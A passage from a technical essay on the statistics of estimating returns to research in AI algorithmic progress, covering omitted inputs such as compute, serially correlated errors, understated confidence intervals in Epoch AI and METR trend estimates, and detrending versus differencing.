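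An effective sample size of 0.4 is not meant literally. The rule compares the data with uncorrelated series that vary just as widely, and the wide variation in series that grow a thousandfold recovers some precision. But the rule may be too generous, because it assumes that errors in different years are independent and treats all of the leftover variation as real, when some of it could be measurement error. For example, if an author count dips because a catalogue changed how it tags papers, ρ falls and the effective sample size rises, even though the dip contains no information about research.

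Collinearity distorts the estimate of r much less than the estimates of λ and β, because their ratio is still right if both are too high by the same proportion. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues combined their single growth figure with broad prior assumptions and got 90 per cent ranges of 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and 0.22 to 4.1 for β. The range for r was much narrower, 0.82 to 2.42, and its median of 1.44 was almost the same as the simple ratio of growth rates, 1.45. But their prior allowed only positive values of λ, which ruled out the no-effect baseline before they looked at any data. The range is therefore only an estimate of how large r is if the law holds.

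The more steadily the two series grow, the better the ratio approximates r, but the less anyone can learn from them about whether the law holds. Stockfish's efficiency and testing effort are less closely correlated, so Erdil and colleagues could estimate λ and β separately with fairly small standard errors, but the ratio for Stockfish was wrong by a factor of three.

### Inputs missing from the count

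Even if research drives efficiency, its estimated return depends on what counts as research. A measure based on the number of researchers leaves out the compute they use for experiments, ideas from neighbouring fields and improvements in training data. If these also increase over the same period, the calculation attributes the entire efficiency gain to the researchers.

The size of the error is easy to work out on a steady path. Suppose that research input combines staff and compute, and that a 1 per cent rise in compute raises the total by w per cent, while a 1 per cent rise in staff raises it by 1 − w per cent. Then

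g_I = w × (compute growth) + (1 − w) × (staff growth)

Leaving compute out makes r too high if compute grew faster than staff, and too low if it grew more slowly.

A calculation for OpenAI shows how much this matters. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the company's compute spending has grown at about 1.3 a year in logarithms (3.7-fold) and its staff at about 0.85 (2.3-fold). The weight w comes from its budget. If a laboratory spends its money well, the last dollar spent on compute brings as much progress as the last dollar spent on staff, and each input's weight then equals its share of spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which puts the compute share at 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75 per cent. The midpoint is 0.67, so

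g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

With efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, r is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. The table shows how it changes with other choices.

| Research input | g_I | r if efficiency triples each year | r if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.29 | 2.71 |
| Compute only | 1.30 | 0.85 | 1.77 |
| Both, w = 0.59 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Both, w = 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
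| Both, w = 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 1.94 |

The exact weight hardly matters, but counting only staff or only compute moves r from one side of the threshold to the other. The disputed growth rate of efficiency matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of exactly 1 because they assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year. If input grew 2.5-fold instead, their r would be 1.2, and if it grew 3.5-fold, 0.88. Nobody knows research input well enough to choose between those figures.

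The calculation takes its weights for staff and compute from a budget. Estimating the weights by regression, with staff and compute as separate variables, would make the collinearity worse, because both have risen steeply along with efficiency.

The OpenAI figures also leave out everyone who works elsewhere, though OpenAI draws on academic research and other outside work. The Transformer, for instance, relies on residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a neural network that were inspired by work in computer vision. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at the big labs, so including it would lower g_I and raise r. If universities supplied half of the useful research and their input grew at 0.3 a year (both figures are invented), g_I would be about 0.73 and r about 1.5. Erdil and colleagues point out that the choice between a narrow and a broad measure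 matters most in young fields, where the narrow measure starts from a very low base and can grow far faster.

Experimental compute also matters because the r > 1 threshold assumes that total research input rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. If the stock of chips is fixed and compute has a weight of 0.67, doubling the number of researchers raises total input by only about a quarter. The figure to compare with the threshold is then r times the weight on labour, which is 0.96 × 0.33, or about 0.32. Even if efficiency rose tenfold a year, that figure would be only about 0.66. Counting staff alone gives 1.29, which overstates the returns and also leaves out the compute bottleneck.

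How tight the bottleneck is depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024. The two inputs substitute for each other in one version of their model, but each is of little use without the other in a second version, which accounts for experiments having to keep up with the size of the largest AI models. These data therefore do not settle the question.

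### Research capital in the United States

Economists have the same problem with much longer series. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find in the United States, because the number of researchers has risen greatly while productivity growth has not. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, objected that this argument leaves out research capital, meaning laboratories, instruments and computers. They built a research capital series for 1968–2019 and used patent applications as their main measure of new ideas.

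Research capital grew by 3.4 per cent a year and research labour by 2.1 per cent. Patent applications grew by 3.2 per cent, close to the rate for capital. Growiec and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between the two inputs, which measures how readily one can replace the other. A value below 1 means that a shortage of one holds back output even if the other is plentiful. With capital included, the overall productivity of research fell until the 1980s, rose until about 2010 and then began to fall again, instead of falling throughout the period. Growiec and colleagues suggest that an apparent shortage of ideas may be a shortage of the equipment needed to find them.

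One can also calculate the ratio of growth rates from their data. The stock of patents in force, their measure of accumulated ideas, grew by 2.4 per cent a year. Dividing that by the growth of research labour gives 1.15, and dividing it by the growth of research capital gives 0.71. The choice of input therefore determines whether the ratio is above or below 1, much as it does for OpenAI. Both figures are several times the 0.25 that Erdil and colleagues found for US productivity, so the choice of output matters at least as much as the choice of input.

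However, the evidence that research capital is the missing cause is weaker than the growth rates make it seem. In the best-fitting versions of the model, Growiec and colleagues let the productivity of research capital follow a wave over time. That wave accounts for the slow growth in patents before the early 1980s, the boom that followed and the slowdown after about 2000. The contributions of capital and labour were fairly steady. The inputs thus explain the common upward trend, which many other things could also explain. The ups and downs might have been more informative, but the model fits them with a flexible curve.

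### If research does drive efficiency

The obvious objection to the no-effect baseline is that it is implausible. Growiec and colleagues write that economists widely acknowledge purposeful research as a fundamental driver of growth. The case seems even stronger for software, because people can often identify the change that produced a gain and the developers who made it. For example, Stockfish's jump in 2020 would not have happened without the developers who added the neural network. Erdil and colleagues themselves call a negative λ unrealistic, and they accept that there may be good reasons outside the data to believe λ is well above zero.

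This is a good reply, and it justifies part of the calculation. If λ is positive for US researchers, r is probably close to 0.25 and ideas are getting harder to find. For AI, the OpenAI calculation becomes an actual estimate of r, with the main uncertainties being what to count as research and how fast efficiency has grown.

But the reply is not enough to justify the calculation. Even if there would be no progress without researchers, adding more of them may not bring more progress. The hundredth team to work on an idea might add nothing. The measured input may also not be the one that matters. If compute limits progress, OpenAI's headcount could double with little effect, although research as a whole is indispensable. The Jones law also assumes that λ and β stay constant as input grows, and the Stockfish anecdote is no evidence for that.

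Knowing that λ is positive also doesn't tell us how large it is. Two fields can both have an r of 1, with λ = β = 1 in the first and λ = β = 0.05 in the second. If research input suddenly rises tenfold, efficiency at first grows ten times as fast as before in the first field, but only 12 per cent faster in the second. Steady growth in the past would have given the same ratio, 1, in both fields.

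## Serially correlated errors and understated uncertainty

The precision of the estimated growth rates matters even when there are good outside reasons to believe that research drives efficiency. The usual standard error assumes independent errors, but errors in AI data tend to persist, largely because of how researchers build the series.

### Why errors in AI series persist

Many AI trends include only models that set a record when they came out. If one model is half a year ahead of the trend, any model that beats it in the next six months must also be above the trend, so one positive error tends to follow another. Charting the best score to date each month makes this worse, because a model that holds the record for five months counts as five observations.

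Researchers also reuse the same tests for years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates efficiency from models tested on three collections of text. Partway through the period, developers began to split words into fragments before training. According to the paper, this switch can lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 30 per cent in an otherwise unchanged network. Later models mostly kept the new method, so any error it introduced persisted.

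Innovations spread slowly as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models on a single capability scale and extended the trend as it stood in September 2024. The resulting forecast was slightly too low for the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, so the forecast errors had a common cause.

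Interpolation creates serial correlation even where there was none. Suppose a researcher measures efficiency every second year, with independent errors, and fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours. The error in each filled-in value is the average of the errors in the years before and after it, so the correlation between one year's error and the next is about 0.67.

### The variance factor

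The Cochrane-Orcutt correction assumes a simple model of persistence in which errors one year apart have correlation φ and errors k years apart have correlation φ^k.

The effect on precision is easiest to derive for an average. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Among n errors, each with variance σ², there are n − 1 pairs one year apart, n − 2 pairs two years apart and so on, and each pair counts twice:

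variance of the sum = σ² [n + 2(n − 1)φ + 2(n − 2)φ² + ...]

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average. When n is large, n − 1 and n − 2 are nearly the same as n, and the terms in φ that matter form a geometric series:

variance of the average ≈ (σ²/n) (1 + 2φ + 2φ² + ...) = (σ²/n) (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/n, so persistence multiplies it by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information, is n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ). With φ = 0.6, the variance is four times as large as it would be with independent errors, and ten observations have an effective sample size of 2.5.

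The same factor applies to the slope of a long trend. A slope is a weighted sum of the observations, and when the explanatory variable rises steadily, neighbouring years get similar weights, so their shared error adds up. If the explanatory variable jumped randomly from year to year, persistent errors would do little harm, because the weights would keep changing sign and the shared error would mostly cancel. Research input rises steadily, so it is close to the worst case.

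### The exact result for ten points

Ten observations are too few for the large-sample formula, but the exact answer for a straight line through time is easy to calculate. Numbering the years from −4.5 to 4.5 makes their average zero and the sum of their squares 82.5.

With independent errors, the variance of the slope is σ²/82.5. Persistence multiplies this by 1 plus twice a sum, with one term for each possible gap between years. Each term is φ^k times the correlation between the year weights at that gap. For gaps of one, two and three years, those correlations are 0.70, 0.41 and 0.15. For longer gaps they are negative, because years at opposite ends of the record have weights of opposite sign and a shared error partly cancels. With φ = 0.6:

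1 + 2 × (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.41 + 0.216 × 0.15 − 0.07) = 2.06

The last term inside the brackets is the total for gaps of four to nine years. The slope's true variance is therefore about 2.1 times what it would be if the errors were independent, much less than the factor of 4 given by the large-sample formula.

The regression also underestimates σ² when errors are slow-moving, because it estimates σ² from its own residuals and the fitted line follows such errors closely. The squared errors add up to 10σ² on average. With independent errors, fitting the level of the line removes 1σ² and fitting the slope removes another 1σ², which leaves 8σ². The regression divides this by 8, which correctly gives σ². With φ = 0.6, the level removes 3.25σ² and the slope 2.06σ². That leaves 4.68σ², and dividing by 8 gives 0.59σ².

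The reported standard error thus omits a factor of 2.06 from the variance and uses an estimate of σ² that is only 0.59 times the true value. The true standard error is √(2.06/0.59) ≈ 1.9 times the reported one. The table repeats this calculation for other values of φ.

| φ | Large-sample variance factor | Effective sample size | Exact variance factor for the slope | Residual variance as a share of the true value | True standard error ÷ reported |
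|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 2.5 |

The square root of the large-sample factor is 2 for φ = 0.6, which is close to the exact 1.9 only because it overstates the increase in the slope's variance and ignores that the residuals are too small. At φ = 0.8, the residuals account for more of the understatement than the slope's variance factor does. A line may seem to fit well because it has absorbed some of the errors.

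With φ = 0.6, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true slope a little under three-quarters of the time. In the earlier ten-observation example, where research had no effect, the regression gave a slope of 1.29 with an interval from 1.10 to 1.47. If the errors had φ = 0.6 with the same reported standard error, an interval 1.9 times as wide would run from 0.94 to 1.64. It would include r = 1 but still exclude zero by a wide margin.

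### Diagnosing it from ten residuals

To apply any of this, a researcher needs to know φ. The natural estimate is the correlation between each residual and the next, but it is much too low in short series. A similar calculation shows that the estimate from ten detrended observations averages only about 0.14 when φ is 0.6, and about −0.2 when the errors are independent.

The fitted line again causes the underestimate. Its residuals must sum to zero and have no remaining slope, so a run of positive residuals forces negative ones elsewhere. Statisticians have known about this bias since at least the 1950s. Ferson and colleagues correct for it by adding (1 + 3φ̂)/n, where φ̂ is the estimate, but that formula suits a series with only its average subtracted. Here it would raise the estimate from 0.14 to 0.28, still less than half the true value.

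When the regression also fits a trend, φ̂ is too low by roughly (2 + 4φ)/n on average. With ten observations, the average estimate is therefore about 0.6φ − 0.2, so adding 0.2 to φ̂ and dividing by 0.6 removes most of the bias. The division also magnifies the noise. If the true φ is 0.6, the large-sample standard deviation of φ̂, √((1 − φ²)/n), is 0.25, and dividing by 0.6 raises it to about 0.4. One standard deviation either way then takes the corrected estimate from 0.2 to 1.0, a range that includes both weak serial correlation, which does little damage, and a random walk.

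The Durbin-Watson test has the same weakness. Its exact critical value depends on the explanatory variable, so Durbin and Watson published two bounds for it. With ten observations and one explanatory variable, a statistic below 0.88 is evidence of positive serial correlation at the 5 per cent level, one above 1.32 is not, and one in between is inconclusive. When the explanatory variable is a steady trend, the exact critical value lies close to the upper bound, which narrows the inconclusive range.

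The Durbin-Watson test usually misses serial correlation in short series. When the errors have a first-order autocorrelation of φ = 0.6, the approximation 2(1 − φ) gives a statistic of 0.8. With ten detrended observations, however, the statistic averages about 1.5, which is above both critical bounds, and the test detects the correlation only about one time in three. In a series this short, a Durbin-Watson statistic that looks fine is therefore weak evidence that the errors are independent.

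Measurement noise hides persistence even in long series. Ferson and colleagues simulated stock returns as a persistent component plus a lot of independent noise. Even in samples of 2,000 observations, the residuals showed only mild serial correlation, although false findings were a serious problem. The same could happen with AI efficiency if large independent errors, for example in estimates of training compute, obscure persistent differences in progress.

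### Correcting the standard error

Economists most often use a method that Newey and West introduced in 1987. It leaves the estimated slope unchanged and recalculates its variance by adding the products of residuals one year apart, two years apart, and so on up to a chosen lag, giving less weight to longer lags. In a large sample, these products measure how much the errors move together.

With ten observations, the Newey-West correction understates the standard error of the trend slope even more than the ordinary formula does. A common rule of thumb gives two lags for a series this short. With two lags and a φ of 0.6, the Newey-West variance averages only about 19 per cent of the true variance, so the true standard error is about 2.3 times the reported one, compared with 1.9 times for the ordinary formula. Some software multiplies the Newey-West variance by n/(n − 2), which lowers the ratio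 to 2.0, still slightly worse than the ordinary formula.

This happens because residuals two years apart tend to have opposite signs after detrending, even though the underlying errors are positively correlated. The products of these residuals therefore tend to be negative, which lowers the Newey-West variance estimate as if the errors cancelled out. Adding lags doesn't fix this. If every lag were included at full weight, the estimated variance would be exactly zero, because a regression makes its residuals uncorrelated with the explanatory variable.

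Simulations at larger sample sizes also show that using more lags can make false findings more likely. Ferson and colleagues simulated very persistent expected returns and calculated the t-statistic threshold needed to keep false findings to 5 per cent. With 66 observations and a procedure that examined up to 12 lags, the threshold was 2.9. It rose to 4.8 when the procedure could examine 36 lags, because the estimated standard errors became very noisy. With 824 observations, the threshold was 3.6. They brought it down to 2.2, close to the usual value, only with 5,000 observations and 240 lags.

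Kiefer and Vogelsang (2005) proposed a different correction, which keeps the Newey-West standard error but compares the t-statistic with a larger critical value. They treat the number of lags as a fixed fraction, b, of the sample size and work out how unreliable the standard error is at that fraction. For two lags in ten observations, the "fixed-b" critical value is about 2.9 instead of 1.96. This is an improvement, but their values apply to explanatory variables without a trend. In the ten-point trend with φ = 0.6, the critical value would have to be at least 4.5 (1.96 × 2.3) just to offset the average understatement of the standard error.

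The other family of corrections, which includes Cochrane-Orcutt, transforms the data to remove the persistence in the errors. Cochrane-Orcutt drops the first year, but Prais and Winsten pointed out in 1954 that it can be kept if its data are multiplied by √(1 − φ²), which gives its error the same variance as the rest.

Dropping the first of ten years, as Cochrane-Orcutt does, matters because the end points of a trend carry the most information about its slope. If φ is 0.6 and the researcher knows it, the standard error of the slope under Cochrane-Orcutt is 1.7 times that under Prais-Winsten. It is also 1.6 times the true standard error of an ordinary regression, so the researcher would do better not to transform the data. Prais-Winsten improves on the ordinary regression by only 5 per cent. Its main benefit is that it reports a standard error of the right size, provided that the value used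 for φ is right. With the typical φ estimate of 0.14, the large-sample formula widens the standard error by about 15 per cent, but the correct increase is nearly 90 per cent.

A bootstrap avoids formulas by creating artificial series from the real one, refitting the trend to each and measuring how much the slope varies. The simplest kind draws single residuals at random, which destroys any serial correlation. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive residuals to preserve it. With two-year blocks, only about half of the neighbouring pairs in an artificial series were neighbours in the original, so the method keeps only about half of a correlation that was already too low. Longer blocks keep more of the correlation but allow few distinct series. Ten years contain six overlapping five-year blocks, and each artificial series uses two, so only 36 series are possible.

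In a parametric bootstrap, the researcher simulates new errors from a model with a chosen φ. If the researcher estimates φ from the ten residuals, the intervals will again be too narrow. The method is more useful when the researcher repeats it for several assumed values of φ and reports every result, as in the table above. A reader who thinks φ is between 0.3 and 0.8 can then multiply the reported standard error by 1.3 to 2.5. Ten observations can't narrow this wide range much.

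### Intervals for language-model efficiency

The best-known efficiency estimate is a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got it by fitting a model of performance to data from about 230 language models and bootstrapping it 100 times. Some papers describe many similar models (one contributed 14), so they kept at most three per paper to reduce dependence.

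As a check, they also estimated the correlation between models from the same paper and included it in the fit. The estimate was about 0.45, which they describe as "not very strong". It is strong enough to matter for a trend over time, because models from the same paper also share a publication date. An average of fourteen observations with a correlation of 0.45 between every pair is about as precise as an average of two independent ones.

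Allowing for this correlation changed the doubling time to 8.1 months, with an interval of 2.9 to 13.8 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues regard this as consistent with their main result. That is true in months, but r depends on growth rates, where the change is larger. The original interval corresponds to a g_A between 0.58 and 1.85, and the new one to a g_A between 0.60 and 2.87, which is 1.8 times as wide. If research input grows at 1.15 a year, as in the OpenAI calculation, the upper end for r rises from 1.6 to 2.5. Some of this increase may be noise, because the 2.5th percentile of 100 bootstrap draws depends on the two or three most extreme ones.

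The check treats models from different papers as independent, so it omits errors shared by one company's models and the dependence that arises when several laboratories adopt the same method or test procedure within a year or two. Other uncertainties may matter more. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pooled the ten model structures that predicted best, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

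The 2025 successor does not account for dependence in its efficiency estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues first estimate how much capability rises with training compute within one family of models, such as Meta's LLaMA. They then fit a line through the capability gains that compute does not explain, and calculate the interval from the ordinary standard error of the line's slope. Using the first LLaMA family, they estimate an unexplained gain of 0.30 capability units a year (interval 0.12 to 0.48), which is equivalent to a fivefold efficiency gain per year (interval twofold to tenfold).

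If that line rested on ten evenly spaced models with φ = 0.6, the interval for the yearly gain would widen to between −0.04 and 0.64 units, which ranges from a slight decline in efficiency to a 35-fold gain each year. The number of models and the value of φ are assumptions, but there is other evidence that the reported intervals are too narrow. For the models with the best algorithms at each date, the 95 per cent interval for the yearly gain is 20 to 40 times when estimated from the LLaMA 3.1 family and 2.6 to 4.8 times in a fit from the same paper that pools all models, so the two intervals do not overlap.

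No correction for serial correlation applies to Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, because its interval is based on judgement.

### Intervals for capability trends

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks the general ability of AI models, uses the same capability scale with different units. On the original scale, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To test how much this rate depends on the choice of benchmarks, Ho, Denain and colleagues refitted the scale to 100 random selections of them and got rates from 0.43 to 0.64. But every refit uses the same models, so a stretch of unusually fast releases affects all 100.

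They also looked for a change of pace and found one in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Both slopes lie outside the interval for the overall trend. Progress may really have sped up. It may also be that the trend never changed and a persistent error pushed several models in a row above it, in which case the interval for the overall trend is too narrow.

Their detection method cannot settle this, because on simulated data with independent noise and no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. Persistent errors produce long runs above or below the line, which look like changes of slope, so the true false-alarm rate is probably higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

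METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizons. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date for models from 2019 to 2025. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days.

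That interval comes from 10,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn by resampling groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then individual attempts. It measures how much the trend would change with other tasks of the same kind. The models and their release dates stay fixed, so the interval does not reflect how the trend might have differed if the laboratories had been luckier or slower. In the same paper, the trend for the 2024 models alone has a doubling time of 143 days, well outside the interval.

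Kwa and colleagues discuss dependence between models. If the task set happens to contain easy tasks, every model gets a longer horizon, so the errors are highly correlated. They argue that this makes the slope more reliable than any single horizon. That is true of an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount, because it moves the whole line up and leaves the slope unchanged. This helps explain why the interval for the trend is about 19 per cent either way, while the interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes in METR's January 2026 post on the limits of time horizons.

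The argument fails for errors that affect only some models. Long tasks matter mainly for the strongest recent models, so if METR overestimates how long those tasks take humans, the error is concentrated at the end of the series and makes the fitted line too steep. METR (2026), in a March post on modelling assumptions, considers this likely. It roughly estimates that correcting for noise in task lengths would cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. The published intervals omit this noise. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, also omits it and warns that its intervals are too narrow because they treat the human times as known.

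The effect on the long-run trend is small. If the true horizons of the last three of twelve evenly spaced models were 30 per cent lower than estimated, the trend would look only about 5 per cent too steep. The effect is greater over short periods, because the same error changes the slope of a shorter line more. The March post also describes resampling tasks separately for each model. This is fine for one model's horizon, but it discards information about which errors the models share, which is necessary for calculating a trend interval.

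The table summarises how each interval arises.

| Trend | Estimate and 95% interval | Method | Dependence allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model efficiency, 2024 | Doubles every 8.4 months (4.5–14.3) | Bootstrap, 100 draws | At most three models per paper |
| Same data, alternative fit | 8.1 months (2.9–13.8) | Clustered bootstrap, 100 draws | Correlation within papers |
| Language-model efficiency, 2025 (first LLaMA family) | 5x a year (2x–10x) | Ordinary standard error of the slope | None |
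| Frontier capability, benchmark check | 0.54 units a year (0.43–0.64) | 100 random selections of benchmarks | None between models |
| METR time horizon | Doubles every 207 days (166–240) | Bootstrap over task groups, tasks and attempts | Similarity between tasks |

None of these methods allows for errors that persist from one year to the next. The bootstrap intervals for METR's trend and for the benchmark check also leave out chance variation in which models appeared and when, which an ordinary regression interval includes. Multiplying them by 1.9 therefore wouldn't correct them. That multiplier applies to an interval based on the scatter of yearly observations around a line, the kind a researcher would get from regressing ten annual values of efficiency on time.

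## Detrending, differencing and the tests meant to choose between them

Corrections for serial correlation widen the interval around a slope but leave the shared trend in place. Detrending and differencing, two older remedies, act on the trend itself. Detrending adds time to the regression as a variable, so that the slope reflects only each series' deviations from its own trend line. Differencing replaces each value with its change since the year before. Detrending suits a series that returns to a fixed trend, and differencing suits a random walk. Economists' formal tests for telling the two kinds of series apart need far more than ten observations.

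### Adding a time trend

In the ten-observation example, research has no effect, yet the levels regression gives a slope of 1.29. When the year is added as a second explanatory variable, the regression compares only the noise in log A with the noise in log I. The example assumes the two are uncorrelated, so the slope drops to zero.

Simulations confirm that including a time trend in the regression works for fixed trends. Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, generated 10,000 pairs of unrelated series, each rising by 0.2 a year with independent noise of standard deviation 1. With 50 observations, the ordinary regression showed a significant relation in every pair. With a time trend included, the relation was significant in 5.2 per cent of pairs, about the rate expected from a 5 per cent test.

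Adding a time trend was not enough to prevent spurious results when the noise was persistent. With 100 observations and φ = 0.9 in both series, more than 40 per cent of the regressions still showed a false relation, and more than 30 per cent did with Newey-West standard errors. Wu and colleagues got the rate below 7 per cent by also transforming the data to remove the serial correlation, using a method similar to Cochrane and Orcutt's.

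Including a time trend makes the slope estimate much less precise. In the ten-observation example, log I has a variance of 6.00, of which 0.04 is noise, so time accounts for 99.3 per cent of the variation in research input. The slope has to be estimated from the remaining 0.7 per cent. Its standard error rises from 0.081 to √[(10 × 0.5²/7) / (10 × 0.2²)], or 0.94. The 95 per cent interval runs from −2.2 to 2.2, which includes zero, the threshold of 1 and values well above it. If the true slope were 1, the estimate would be significant only about 15 per cent of the time.

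This gets worse as the growth of research input gets smoother. If the noise in log I were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the standard error would be 3.8. If input exactly tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, log I would be a straight line in time and the regression would have no unique solution.

Measurement error also matters more after detrending. If half of the remaining variance in log I comes from miscounting researchers, the estimated slope will be about half the true one on average. The same miscounting would change the slope of the levels regression by less than 1 per cent, because the trend accounts for nearly all the variance in log I.

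Wu and colleagues tested whether a time trend might hide a real relation. They simulated a relation with a true slope of 0.2, and the regression still detected it easily. But they used 10,000 observations, which should give a t-statistic of about 20. The t-statistic scales with the square root of the sample size, so ten observations would give about 0.6.

### Detrending a random walk

If the series are random walks, fitting a time trend creates spurious patterns. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) regressed random walks without drift, which have no trend, on time and found an R² of around 0.44 regardless of the length of the series. The usual tests for a trend were strongly biased towards finding one, and the Cochrane-Orcutt correction only partly fixed this.

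Nelson and Kang also report that the residuals varied only about 14 per cent as much as the original series, although an R² of 0.44 leaves 56 per cent of the variation unexplained. The figures probably differ because R² measures variation around the walk's average. If the walk's variation is measured from its starting point instead, the theoretical share left in the residuals is 2/15, or about 13 per cent.

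The residuals left after detrending look like a cycle because, with no level or slope, they must cross the fitted line at least twice. A random walk moves slowly, so the crossings appear as a boom followed by a slump, or the reverse. Two unrelated random walks can easily show booms at the same time once both are detrended. Someone studying AI might then match a "boom" in efficiency to a "boom" in hiring when neither happened.

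Wu and colleagues ran a version of this, regressing a random walk on an unrelated trend-stationary series with φ = 0.9 and including a time trend. They found a false relation 46 per cent of the time with 50 observations and 55 per cent with 100. Correcting for serial correlation as well reduced both figures to about 6 per cent, but that correction relies on an estimate of φ, and ten observations are too few to provide one.

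Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, worked out the theory behind such simulations. They showed that standard F tests, which compare how well two models fit, distinguish poorly between a trend and a random walk. They were more positive about the Durbin-Watson statistic as a warning sign, but that is a large-sample result. Over ten years, the statistic averages about 1.3 for a detrended random walk and about 1.5 for trend-stationary errors with φ = 0.6, a difference too small to tell the two apart in a single series.

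### Taking yearly changes

Differencing removes the trend and the serial correlation from a random walk with drift, because each yearly change is the drift plus a new, independent shock. That is why Granger and Newbold's false findings mostly vanished when they used changes instead of levels.

Differencing works less well on a series with independent noise around a fixed trend. Suppose an analyst overestimates efficiency in 2020 by half a log unit. Measured growth is then half a unit too high in 2020 and half a unit too low in 2021. In general, the error in a yearly change is this year's noise minus last year's. If the noise has variance σ², differencing doubles the error variance to 2σ². It also makes independent errors serially correlated, with a covariance of −σ² between consecutive years and therefore an autocorrelation of −0.5.

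The table applies this to ten annual observations, which give nine changes. The level noise in log A is still 0.5. Efficiency growth varies by another 0.2 from year to year for reasons unrelated to measured input, and input growth varies by 0.15. These last two figures are again illustrative.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance from level noise | 2 × 0.5² | 0.50 |
| Error variance from other variation | 0.2² | 0.04 |
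| Total variation in input growth | 9 × 0.15² | 0.2025 |
| Standard error of the slope | √(0.54 / 0.2025) | 1.63 |

If the true slope is near 1, its t-statistic will typically be around 0.6, when significance requires about 2.4. An estimate of exactly 1 would have a 95 per cent interval from −2.9 to 4.9. It would take 96 yearly changes to bring the standard error down to 0.5. (If input growth is persistent, neighbouring errors partly cancel and the true uncertainty is somewhat smaller.)

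Nearly all of the error comes from the level noise. If analysts could measure efficiency exactly, the standard error would be 0.44, so better measurement would reduce the error far more than better statistical methods would.

Leaving the constant out of a growth regression forces the fitted line through the origin, so its slope again reflects the average growth rates. The regression can then look more precise than it is. In this example, where research has no effect, the slope would come out near 1.26 with a t-statistic of about 4, because the shared trend remains in the averages of the yearly changes.

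### What a regression of growth on growth measures

Even with plenty of data, regressing yearly growth in efficiency on yearly growth in research input would not estimate r. Under the Jones law, growth in efficiency depends on the level of research input, so a change in input keeps affecting growth long after the year it happened.

Suppose a field is on its steady path and, at the start of a year, hires enough people to put research input permanently 10 per cent above trend. With λ = 1, efficiency initially grows 10 per cent faster. As efficiency rises above its old path, ideas get harder to find and the extra growth fades. Efficiency eventually settles about r × 10 per cent above the old path. Only part of that gain arrives in the first year. The rest arrives in later years, when input growth is back to normal, so the regression does not link it to the increase in input.

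The share of the adjustment that takes place within a year is 1 − e^(−λ g_I), if the deviations from trend are small. If input growth varies independently from year to year, the regression therefore gives

slope = r × (1 − e^(−λ g_I))

The table applies this to three fields in which r is 1.29 and research input grows at 0.85 a year.

| λ | Share of adjustment in the first year | Slope with yearly changes | Slope with monthly changes |
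|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.74 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.20 | 0.018 |

All three fields have the same returns to research, but their slopes differ by a factor of nearly four. The slope also depends on whether the analyst uses years or months, while r does not, because it is a ratio of two growth rates. A low slope in a growth regression is therefore weak evidence that r is low, since slow adjustment could equally produce it.

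Adding input growth from earlier years helps in principle, because the coefficients on all the years add up to r. But with λ = 0.2, the first five years would capture only 57 per cent of that total, and each added year removes an observation and adds an unknown. The other option is the growth-rate regression from the Jones law, but it has the levels of A and I on the right-hand side, which brings back the two trending series that differencing was meant to remove. Differencing also discards any long-run relation between the levels, which cointegration methods are designed to keep.

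### Unit-root and stationarity tests

The choice between detrending and differencing depends on whether shocks last. A series has a unit root if shocks to it are permanent, as in a random walk. The name comes from the coefficient on last year's value, which is exactly 1. A series is stationary if it has no unit root and fluctuates around a constant average, and trend-stationary if it becomes stationary after detrending.

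David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the best-known test in 1979. For a series y that may have a trend, the researcher fits

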